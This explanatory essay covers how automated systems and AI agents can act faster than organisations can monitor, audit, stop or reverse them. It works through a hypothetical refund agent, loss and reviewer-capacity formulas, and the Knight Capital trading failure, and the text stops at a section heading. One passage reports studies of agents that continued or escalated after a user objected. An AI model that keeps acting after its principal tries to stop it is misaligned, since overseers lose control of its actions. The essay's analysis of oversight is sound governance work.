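# Autonomy–control mismatch in organisations: when automated decisions outrun monitoring, audit and reversal

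## What it means for decisions to outrun control

An autonomy–control mismatch arises when an organisation lets an automated system act faster than it can notice a fault, decide how to respond, stop the system and repair the damage. The system may be a program that trades shares, a filter that removes posts from a social network, or software that suspends a welfare payment. Increasingly it is an AI agent, which uses a language model to plan and take actions through software tools, often over many steps. The problem is much older than AI agents, and a mathematician, a psychologist and a sociologist had described most of it by 1984.

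In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs an AI agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. At 2 a.m. a routine update changes how the product catalogue lists sets of items, and the agent starts refunding a customer's whole order whenever one item arrives broken. It pays four such refunds a minute, and nobody is on duty. At 7 a.m. a bookkeeper opens the overnight accounts and sees that the refund total is far too high. She spends twenty minutes finding the manager who may suspend the agent and convincing him that the cause is a fault rather than damaged stock. An engineer then needs ten minutes to cut the agent off from the payment system. By 7.30 a.m. the agent has paid 1,320 wrong refunds. The retailer spends three weeks asking for the money back, and some customers never return it.

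The steps in this story form a chain of correction: act, notice, decide, stop, undo. The agent's decision rate, the number of actions it takes per unit of time, was four refunds a minute. The detection delay, from the first faulty refund until someone recognised the fault, was five hours. The intervention delay, from recognition until the agent stopped, was half an hour, including the time taken to decide. The governance cycle, the time the retailer needed to notice, decide, stop the agent and correct the results, was a little over three weeks. The loss before stopping grows with the decision rate and the two delays, and falls with the amount the retailer can recover.

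Delays at these links led to very different numbers of refunds. The agent had paid 1,200 before anybody knew of the fault. If the manager had answered and agreed at once, it would have paid 80 fewer. If an alarm had sounded at 2.15 and the response had still taken half an hour, the total would have been 180.

A clerk with the same wrong catalogue, handling twelve refunds an hour, would have paid 66 refunds by 7.30 and might have grown suspicious well before that. The clerk's slowness would have been a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one. An article from INFORMS (2026), the operations-research society, argues that organisations adopt agents specifically to remove this human bottleneck, and so lose a way to catch mistakes just as the capacity for harm grows. It mentions agents that looped indefinitely on a flawed instruction, and errors that passed from one agent into another's decision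 before anyone knew of a problem.

### Autonomy, monitoring, audit and reversal

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's autonomy as "the degree to which it can decide on and execute actions independently". In an organisation, this takes the form of permissions that set which tools the agent may use, up to what amount, and whether it must wait at an approval gate, where a person has to permit the action. These gates are part of the software around the model, which turns the model's output into actions. Somebody therefore chooses how much autonomy the agent has, and the same model can run with a refund limit of £20 or with no limit.

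Monitoring means watching a system while it acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as continuing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The benchmark matters as much as the observation, because a screen showing the retailer's refunds per hour would have helped nobody who did not know the usual figure. Monitoring changes nothing until someone intervenes by correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case upwards. According to the paper, that person must understand enough to see that action is necessary and have the means to carry it out.

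Audit examines the record afterwards. It can find what live monitoring misses, such as a pattern that shows only across thousands of cases, but it is limited to what the record contains. If the retailer's log lists each payment without the reason for it, an auditor will see 1,320 refunds that look valid.

Reversal repairs the effects of a decision. A bank, for example, can cancel a fraudulent transfer if it acts in time. Other actions are compensable: the organisation cannot undo them exactly but can offset their effects, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. It can neither undo nor offset some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. A company can be good at one of monitoring, audit and reversal but very bad at another. If nobody can stop or undo an action, even perfect monitoring only records the damage. Broad powers to reverse payments are also of little use if the audit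 comes after the money has gone.

### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms often used interchangeably, by timing and by level. Control works before or during an action and inside the operation, through measures such as a payment ceiling, a restricted set of tools or an off switch. Oversight belongs to management and governance, or comes after the event. It includes testing a system for weaknesses before release, reviewing past decisions and hearing appeals. They also class an alarm that alerts a person to unusual behaviour as oversight. On their account, all preventive oversight needs a control to act through, so an alarm prevents harm only if it leads to the use of a control.

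The line between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also use "active oversight" for cases where a person watches in real time and can step in, which looks much like control. They concede that classification is partly a management decision. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can count as a production system plus separate oversight, or as one larger system with control built in. Gaube and colleagues count live intervention as human oversight, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer on AI agents, defines oversight broadly as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address failures. Whatever a measure is called, the practical test for an organisation is whether it can change an action before it takes effect, because if it cannot, the organisation is relying on reversal.

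In Manheim and Homewood's scheme, every form of oversight requires detection. They suggest measuring supervision by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the retailer reviews 90 per cent of refunds, its reviewers catch half of the errors in those refunds, and it repairs 60 per cent of the errors they catch. It then corrects only 27 per cent of its errors. The measure does not include time, so a repair after a year counts the same as a repair after an hour unless the organisation includes a deadline in its definition of remediation.

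### Wiener, Bainbridge and Perrow

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, discussed this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a 1959 lecture. He grants that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to have any effect, just as a driver can hit a wall before having time to perceive it and brake.

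Wiener writes that human action is feedback action, meaning that people steer by information about results. Being able to change a machine's course is therefore not enough, because people also need information that shows when to do so. He compares this with ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles and motor nerves still cannot stand because they get no signals about their body's position. The retailer likewise had a working off switch all night but lacked the information that would have shown it was needed.

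Wiener's two examples illustrate delays at different links of the chain. The fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop, illustrates an intervention delay. Wiener remarks that if the boy had to search his master's library for the spell, he might drown before he found it. The second example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, illustrates a detection delay. The factory may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if nothing in the factory moves at electronic speed. The problem comes from what Wiener calls "two distinct time scales", and he adds that similar problems arise whichever of the two parties is faster.

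Wiener therefore warns that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Besides getting the purpose right in advance, an organisation can slow the action down or make it easier to reverse.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers-playing program, disagreed in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. That answers a fear about where a machine's purposes come from, but it does not address speed, since an agent that follows its instructions exactly can still pay 1,320 refunds before the working day begins. In draft comments two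 decades later, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done. This has some force as a verdict on the general record up to then, but it does not help anyone decide which particular system needs a means of slowing or stopping it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the position of the person who monitors an automated system, about whom Wiener had said little. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a human operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks on what basis the operator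 could judge the results, when the firm installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

Human attention also limits monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, which leaves the problem of noticing when an alarm breaks. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected. Staff who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the state of the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. The vigilance finding concerns displays where little happens, so it does not directly apply to someone who struggles with the number of agent actions they must approve.

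Bainbridge matches the response to the speed of the failure. If a process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is enough. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she requires a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

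The harm done by a late response depends on what the faulty action affects, and the sociologist Charles Perrow's concept of tight coupling helps explain why. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", a line quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow lists the signs: processing cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. His counterexample is a university, whose parts interact in complicated ways but which can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

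Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interaction, where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each of which the staff could have handled alone. The operators saw correct but misleading readings, followed their training and made matters worse. More than half the core melted, and a newcomer's insight about two hours in saved the rest. Operators can notice that something is wrong without knowing what to do. Perrow also identified a dilemma about who should decide. Tight coupling calls for quick central decisions by people who see the whole system, while complexity calls for decisions by people close enough to understand unusual local failures. In the retailer's case, the manager controlled the switch but lacked the bookkeeper's knowledge.

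Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's description of the danger but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify, install interlocks or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control deliberately loosens the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected before it endangers anyone. Their view seems the better guide for most organisations, because coupling is often a design choice. If the retailer had held every refund for a day before paying it, the agent could have worked just as fast and the bookkeeper would have arrived in time.

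Speed alone is a poor warning sign. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, lists conditions that justify giving a system more autonomy. These include that the action is reversible, that an independent check exists and that the system's makers have measured how well it works. The paper names sorting security alerts as a task that already qualifies.

### Other names for the problem

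"Autonomy–control mismatch" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Other writers have named parts of the problem. Manheim and Homewood use "speed mismatches" for cases where harm occurs before a control system can react, or before a person can understand and respond. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses "paradox of autonomy and supervisability", a phrase it credits to Lawless and Sofge (2017), for systems that operate faster than people can react, which makes live monitoring ineffective.

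*Relic* (2026), a paper on lasting organisations of AI agents, distinguishes "temporal mismatch" from "representation mismatch", in which people cannot follow what the agents are doing because the information comes in a form made for machines. Across four paired walkthroughs, an interface that put a go-between first was consistently easier to follow. That sample is small, but even if the result holds, temporal mismatch can remain, because a person who understands the situation perfectly may still deliberate more slowly than the agents act. The interface could pause the agents while the person decides, but according to the paper, if every important decision needs a pause, the workflow keeps waiting for its human operator.

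Some terms for this mismatch concern the volume of decisions. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a "throughput-capacity gap" between the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval and the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for the point at which review can no longer keep up. Data & Society uses "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. That gap is a source of faults, but whether it leads to a large loss depends on the chain of correction.

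### Three problems that look similar

A bad decision rule does harm at any speed. If the retailer's policy were to refuse refunds to customers in poor districts, a careful clerk who applied it once an hour would wrong each customer as much as the agent would. Slowing the system down is a fair way to test whether the rule is at fault. If each decision is still wrong when people have ample time to examine it, the rule needs changing. Speed then determines how many people the rule harms before anyone changes it.

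Someone who spots a fault may also lack the authority to stop it. Suppose a night clerk had noticed the refunds at 2.05 but had no permission to suspend the agent. Detection would have taken five minutes, but the refunds would have continued until the manager woke up. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the reverse, a reviewer whose signature is valid but who no longer has the time, attention or access to understand what they approve. They call the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to decide and the capacity to understand. Their argument is a model, and they do not measure the point at which reviewers lose that capacity. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which deals with the laboratories that build advanced AI, likewise separates the authority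 to intervene from the "temporal capacity" to use it in time. The night clerk needs permission to suspend the agent, while the overloaded reviewer needs fewer decisions or more time for each.

Legislation that lags behind technology is a different problem. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, show that the European Union drew up its AI Act before AI agents came into wide use, and argue that the Act assumes systems with stable risks and clear boundaries, which agents do not have. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, but the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Only legislators can shorten this delay of years, whereas the retailer could have shortened its delay of five and a half hours with an alarm and a change to the night rota.

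## How to calculate when action is too fast for its controls

An organisation can estimate the damage from a fault in advance if it knows how fast the system acts and how long it takes to stop the system. In the retailer's case, the agent paid 240 wrong refunds an hour for five and a half hours, a total of 1,320. The same arithmetic gives a delay threshold, the delay beyond which a fault would do more damage than the organisation can accept. A separate calculation gives a capacity threshold, the rate above which decisions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. An organisation can exceed either threshold without exceeding the other.

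### The delay threshold

The loss before stopping is the product of five quantities:

loss = r × p × c × (1 − u) × T

Here r is the decision rate, p is the share of decisions that are wrong during the fault, c is the cost of each error, and u is the share of that cost the organisation later recovers. T is the detection delay plus the intervention delay. The formula treats all five as constant throughout the fault.

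Suppose a larger retailer runs an agent that decides 2,000 refunds an hour. After a faulty update, 20 per cent of its refunds are wrong. Each wrong refund is for £50, and the retailer eventually gets back 40 per cent of the money. Staff take four hours to notice the fault and another half an hour to stop the agent. The agent makes 400 wrong refunds an hour, worth £20,000. After recoveries, the retailer loses £12,000 an hour, or £54,000 over the 4.5 hours.

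If the retailer can bear no more than £15,000 from a single fault, it can rearrange the formula to find the highest safe rate or the longest safe delay:

highest safe r = tolerance ÷ (p × c × (1 − u) × T)

longest safe T = tolerance ÷ (r × p × c × (1 − u))

With a delay of 4.5 hours, every extra refund per hour adds £27 to the loss, so keeping the loss to £15,000 limits the agent to about 555 refunds an hour. If the agent keeps its full speed, staff have 1.25 hours to notice the fault and stop it. The retailer can also reduce both speed and delay, since 1,000 refunds an hour with a delay of 2.5 hours produces the same £15,000 loss. Raising u, the share the retailer recovers, from 0.4 to 0.7 halves the loss, because the unrecovered share falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To turn the result into an enforced rate limit, the retailer has to make further choices, such as how to handle a genuine surge in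 complaints.

Part of this formula already appears in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026), which multiplies an AI agent's action rate by "governance latency", the time between a policy decision and its enforcement. In Sharma's illustration, 5,000 medical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, day and night, and a new policy takes 14 days to reach them, so they make 168 million recommendations under the old policy. Sharma labels all of these unsafe, which overstates the harm, because the new policy would presumably have allowed many of them. Our formula includes p for this reason. If the policy change affected one recommendation in a thousand, 168,000 would be wrong.

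Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar formula from one used in banking. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount at stake. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee substitute the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. They then add time, so expected harm becomes the rate of harmful actions multiplied by duration, reach and severity.

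Including time in the calculation makes a large difference for fast systems. A formula based on the probability of at least one harmful action does not distinguish one such action from a thousand. According to Nagaraj and Lee, it understates expected harm by a factor of about 1.6 when the expected number of harmful actions is one. The refund agent makes 1,800 wrong refunds in 4.5 hours, so the formula would understate its harm by a factor of about 1,800.

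Their analysis also bears on how to count r. When many agents share one underlying model, a fault in that model affects all of them at once, so adding more agents does not average out the risk. If the retailer runs four agents that each decide 500 refunds an hour from the same catalogue, a catalogue fault affects all 2,000 decisions. Calculated separately, each agent's loss would be a tolerable £13,500, but the four losses add up to the same £54,000. Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers and leave estimating real ones to later work.

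### When the delay ends

T runs until the system has stopped acting on the fault, which may be well after somebody objects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and agents. In 60 of them, the fault was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. Another 42 were failed stops or handoffs, and in 25 of those the agent continued or escalated after receiving the user's objection. An organisation that starts timing the repair at the first complaint will therefore underestimate T.

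Multiplying by T suits harm that builds up steadily, such as losses from wrong refunds. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file, do all their harm at one moment, so stopping them helps only if it happens before then. For such cases *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the share of failures the monitor detects, the share of those it detects in time, and the share of those the response contains. If the shares are 90, 50 and 80 per cent, monitoring prevents 36 per cent of the harm. If no detection comes in time, monitoring prevents none of the harm, even if it detects every failure.

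The calculation assumes that the monitor catches harmful and harmless failures equally often. If it mostly catches the harmless ones, the formula underestimates the remaining harm. *R-BED* also warns that a single cause can set off so many failures at once that the people responding cannot handle them all. Monitoring may then reduce the expected loss over a year without reducing the loss on the worst day.

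### The capacity threshold

Reviewers can examine decisions properly only if they have enough time for all of them:

volume × review time per item ≤ reviewer time

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states this condition for institutions such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where accountable people must judge material that AI helps others produce. The condition applies equally to a company's own agents.

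Suppose the retailer sends one refund in ten to human reviewers, who need three minutes for each. At 2,000 refunds an hour, reviewers receive ten hours of work every hour, in the form of 200 reviews. Ten reviewers can just keep up if the work arrives evenly. Eight reviewers can complete only 160 reviews an hour, so the queue grows by 40 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 320 refunds are waiting, and a refund that joins the queue then will wait two hours. If nobody clears the queue between shifts, it reaches 1,600 refunds after five shifts, which is ten hours of work for all eight reviewers.

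Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, give a general rule for calculating the backlog at each step. It equals the previous backlog plus new arrivals minus the number of items reviewers can handle, and it cannot fall below zero. A backlog from a busy hour can clear during a quiet one, but if average arrivals stay above capacity, the backlog grows without limit.

The effect of the backlog depends on whether reviewers check refunds before or after the agent pays them. If an approval gate holds each refund until a reviewer approves it, the money is safe but customers wait. If reviewers check refunds after payment, the time in the queue adds to the detection delay. A two-hour queue would by itself exceed the 1.25 hours the retailer can tolerate. A shortage of reviewers can therefore breach the delay threshold even if the agent works no faster.

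Long waits begin before the team reaches its limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory to people who check AI output. In its model, the average wait is proportional to the share of reviewer time in use divided by the share that is free. If one reviewer needs three minutes per item on average, with considerable variation between items and random arrivals, the average wait is 3 minutes when work fills half of the reviewer's time, 12 minutes at 80 per cent and 57 minutes at 95 per cent. At 100 per cent it grows without limit, because the reviewer can never make up the time lost in quiet spells. A team that must answer quickly therefore needs to stay well below the limit given by the capacity formula.

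"Review time per item" should also include the time spent repairing errors that reviewers miss. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts contain errors that escape the check and need long repairs later, which raises the average to 0.85 hours. The AI route still saves time on average. However, when the manual team would be busy less than about three-quarters of the time, tasks wait longer with AI than they would under manual work, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it.

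The share of cases that needs review can also be hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases, while the second needed review of 29.6 per cent. At 2,000 refunds an hour and three minutes per review, the first would need about 39 reviewers and the second about 30.

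Managers can make a backlog disappear by giving each item less time. Eight reviewers could handle 200 refunds an hour if they spent 2.4 minutes on each instead of three. The best evidence of how this affects review comes from patent examination, where some promotions cut the hours that examiners get for each application. Naito cites research finding that examiners then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average. These were trained people judging applications one at a time, so the effect requires neither AI nor great speed. Less time led to worse review, but the research doesn't establish how little time is too little.

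Error counts can hide this decline, because an organisation sees only the errors that its reviewers catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors and miss 40. If volume doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 30 per cent of errors, the daily report still shows 60, but they now miss 140.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model suggests that even careful reviewers will skip some checks without being told to. Time spent on one item delays all the others, so a busy reviewer checks only the items that look most likely to be wrong. In one illustration, drafts with less than about an 11 per cent chance of error pass unchecked. When risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, that cut-off rises to about 33 per cent, so scrutiny falls as the work becomes more dangerous. Tiredness adds to the problem, and *Oversight Has a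 Capacity* (2026) finds that sending every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer.

Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. To see whether reviewers are coping, managers should track how long items have been waiting, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, Reid and colleagues advise slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

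### Why hiring falls behind compound growth

Adding reviewers works as long as their number can keep pace with the load. Naito proves that it eventually cannot if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Let the load, which is volume multiplied by review time, grow at a yearly rate g. Let capacity start at s times the load, with s greater than 1, and each year gain a fraction a of its starting level. The load catches up after t years, when

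(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

Taking logarithms turns the left side into t × ln(1 + g), a rising straight line, and the right side into ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t), a curve that flattens over time. The line starts below the curve, because capacity is larger at first, and must cross it exactly once.

Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs and each year hires enough staff to add a tenth of its starting capacity. If its load grows by 30 per cent a year, the load overtakes capacity after about 3.9 years. Doubling the rate of hiring postpones this to about 5.5 years. With the original rate of hiring, halving the load's growth to 15 per cent postpones it to about 9.9 years.

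Naito's own figures show the same for one-off measures. At 30 per cent growth, and with no further hiring, doubling capacity delays the point at which load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years, because the remaining 5 per cent keeps growing at the old rate. The outcome changes only if the load stops growing or capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load. For human review, the second option would require the number of trained reviewers to grow as fast as AI-assisted output.

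The proof is sound, but it applies to a given institution only if its assumptions hold there. Naito calls the capacity condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis" and has not estimated the growth rates from any office's records. Some evidence suggests that volume is rising. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. But one month does not establish a growth rate. Naito found no direct evidence on whether each item is also taking longer to review.

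Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit material, errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can settle whether an item is correct, and a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes. The retailer does not fit this description well. Its volume depends on how many customers complain, and it can give the agent less to do. The argument better fits a company that keeps adding agents while requiring a manager to approve their work, because the company itself creates the compound growth.

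### When the truth arrives late

A fast system makes many errors in a short time, but this helps people discover its faults sooner only if each error becomes visible soon after the decision. Reid and colleagues observe that mistakes in software surface quickly because programs can test the code, whereas a legal document needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. When only an appeal can show whether a decision was wrong, finding out may take months.

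Suppose an office uses software to decide applications, and the software wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. One in five of those applicants appeals, and all of them win. The office starts investigating once it has lost 20 appeals. The table compares two decision rates, each with appeals ruled on the same day and after 60 days.

| Decisions a day | Time to an appeal ruling | Days until 20 lost appeals | Wrong refusals by then |
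|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Same day | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | Same day | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 60 days | 70 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 60 days | 61 | 6,100 |

With same-day rulings, the faster system does no more harm before detection than the slower one, because it makes errors ten times as fast but the office notices them ten times as soon. With a 60-day wait for a ruling, the faster system brings the investigation forward by only nine days and raises wrong refusals from 700 to 6,100.

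The detection delay in this example is the time until an outcome is known plus the time needed to collect enough outcomes to reveal a pattern. A higher decision rate shortens only the second. Once the wait for each ruling makes up most of the delay, T is nearly fixed, so the loss rises almost in proportion to r.

An office can detect errors sooner by checking a sample of decisions. If experts re-examined 100 of each day's decisions with enough time to judge them properly, they would find about ten errors a day and reach 20 in two days. At 1,000 decisions a day, the software would by then have made 200 wrong refusals instead of 6,100. At half an hour per case, the checks take 50 hours of expert work a day, so the office needs spare review capacity to shorten its detection delay. A sudden rise in the refusal rate takes less work to detect and appears the same day, but the extra refusals might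 be correct.

### How firm the thresholds are

The capacity limit applies whatever the organisation thinks of the risk. If more work arrives on average than reviewers can do, either the queue grows or some items get less attention than they need. The delay limit, however, depends on how much loss the organisation chooses to accept. The refund agent itself doesn't change when it passes 555 refunds an hour. A retailer that could accept a loss of £60,000 would consider the agent safe at full speed, while one that could accept only £1,500 would have to hold it to about 55 refunds an hour.

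The choice of tolerance is harder to justify when other people bear the harm. A retailer that overpays refunds loses its own money, so it can decide how much loss to tolerate. If the agent wrongly refused refunds, customers would lose money, and a tolerance based on the retailer's accounts would omit most of the harm. The value of c has to include the harm to everyone the error affects.

The organisation must also guess p before the fault occurs. The last faulty update made 20 per cent of refunds wrong, but the next might make all of them wrong. The same delay would then cost £270,000, and the highest safe rate would fall to about 111 refunds an hour. A cautious retailer would base p on a bad case rather than on the last fault. It would also consider how often faults happen, since a £15,000 loss every month comes to £180,000 a year.

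In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review fails suddenly rather than gradually. Once decisions exceed reviewers' capacity by some factor, the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and approval becomes a ritual. They maintain that their argument depends only on this factor existing, not on its value. Some minimum surely exists, as nobody can assess a complicated change to a program in two seconds, but it does not follow that review collapses at that point. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers become less thorough gradually, starting before the team reaches capacity. The patent evidence fits this model better, because examiners who lost some of their time did somewhat worse work but did not stop examining. An organisation should therefore reduce the load before review visibly breaks down.

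### Automated controls and the slowest human step

Both thresholds appear to be based on people doing the checking and stopping, but software can do much of this far faster. How much it reduces the loss depends on which delay it removes. The retailer's staff took four hours to notice the fault and another half hour to stop the agent. Software that stops the agent as soon as staff notice the fault reduces the loss only from £54,000 to £48,000. An alarm that detects the fault within a minute reduces it to about £6,200, even if staff still have to stop the agent. If the alarm also stops the agent automatically, the loss is about £200.

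The main constraint is therefore the slowest step that still needs a person. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one system to another in 27 seconds. Nobody can notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time, but people can decide beforehand what the software should block. After an automatic halt, someone has to find out whether the alarm was right and restart the agent, and until then 2,000 customers an hour wait for an answer.

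Many organisations have kept such human steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on Pan and colleagues' study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68 per cent of the systems, agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Automation works best when someone can state the rule in advance. Sharma proposes building the rules into how a language model generates output, so that it cannot produce a forbidden instruction. Sharma aims to enforce a rule in under a millisecond but has not yet measured this on the intended hardware. The design controls only the form of an action, so it cannot block a permitted action that is harmful in context. It would have let the retailer's wrong refunds through, because a refund for a whole order is a valid instruction. A rule comparing each refund with the price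 of the broken item would have caught them, if somebody had thought to write it and the faulty catalogue still held the right price. Sharma's system passes cases that need judgement to a person.

False alarms from automated checks also create work for reviewers. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers if most actions are harmless. Suppose 1 per cent of the 2,000 refunds are wrong, and a check flags all of those plus 2 per cent of the correct ones. It flags about 60 refunds an hour, of which about 40 are correct. At three minutes each, the flags keep three reviewers fully occupied. That is far fewer than the 100 needed to check every refund, but the capacity threshold still applies to the flags.

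Using one AI system to check another leaves open who checks the checking system. Naito argues that a person who must answer for errors cannot rely on a verifier that nobody has verified. Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated tests can weaken human review, because busy reviewers look at the passing test results instead of the work itself. Both arguments are strongest where someone must sign off each decision individually. An organisation can instead make a person responsible for the checking system as a whole and have experts test it on samples, which takes far fewer hours than reviewing every decision. Romanchuk and Bondar also suggest moving responsibility from single decisions to batches or whole systems. This frees reviewers' time only if the samples are large enough to reveal rare errors and those errors are confirmed soon enough to act on.

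Controls that work after the event can do the least about actions that nobody can undo. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stop switches and rollbacks will be effective for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of detection or recovery can replace prevention against irreversible harm. They assume that review cannot intercept the harmful action. An approval gate does intercept it, by holding the action until someone has examined it, so the gate counts as prevention. It also limits the agent to as many of these actions as its reviewers have time to examine.

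## Monitoring and stopping: losses in automated trading

Share trading is one of the few industries with exact records of when a fault began, when someone noticed it and when the system stopped, because computers time-stamp every order and regulators publish their findings after a large failure. The best-known case is that of Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software ran for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million.

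### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, the failure arose in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had kept Power Peg from sending more child orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep placing orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

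In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg, and set it to run when an order carried the marker that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians installed the new code on the SMARS servers a few at a time, but one technician missed the last of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, so nobody realised that the marker would still start Power Peg on that server.

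The first warning came at 8.01 a.m. on the day of the launch, when an internal system began sending staff automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. The e-mails concerned a different set of orders from those that later caused the loss, but both problems came from the faulty installation. Anyone who had followed up the first e-mail would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the installation before the market opened.

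When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them.

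Over the 45 minutes, Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Its loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but this is only a rough guide to the cost of delay, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could unwind its positions.

### Seeing the problem without stopping it

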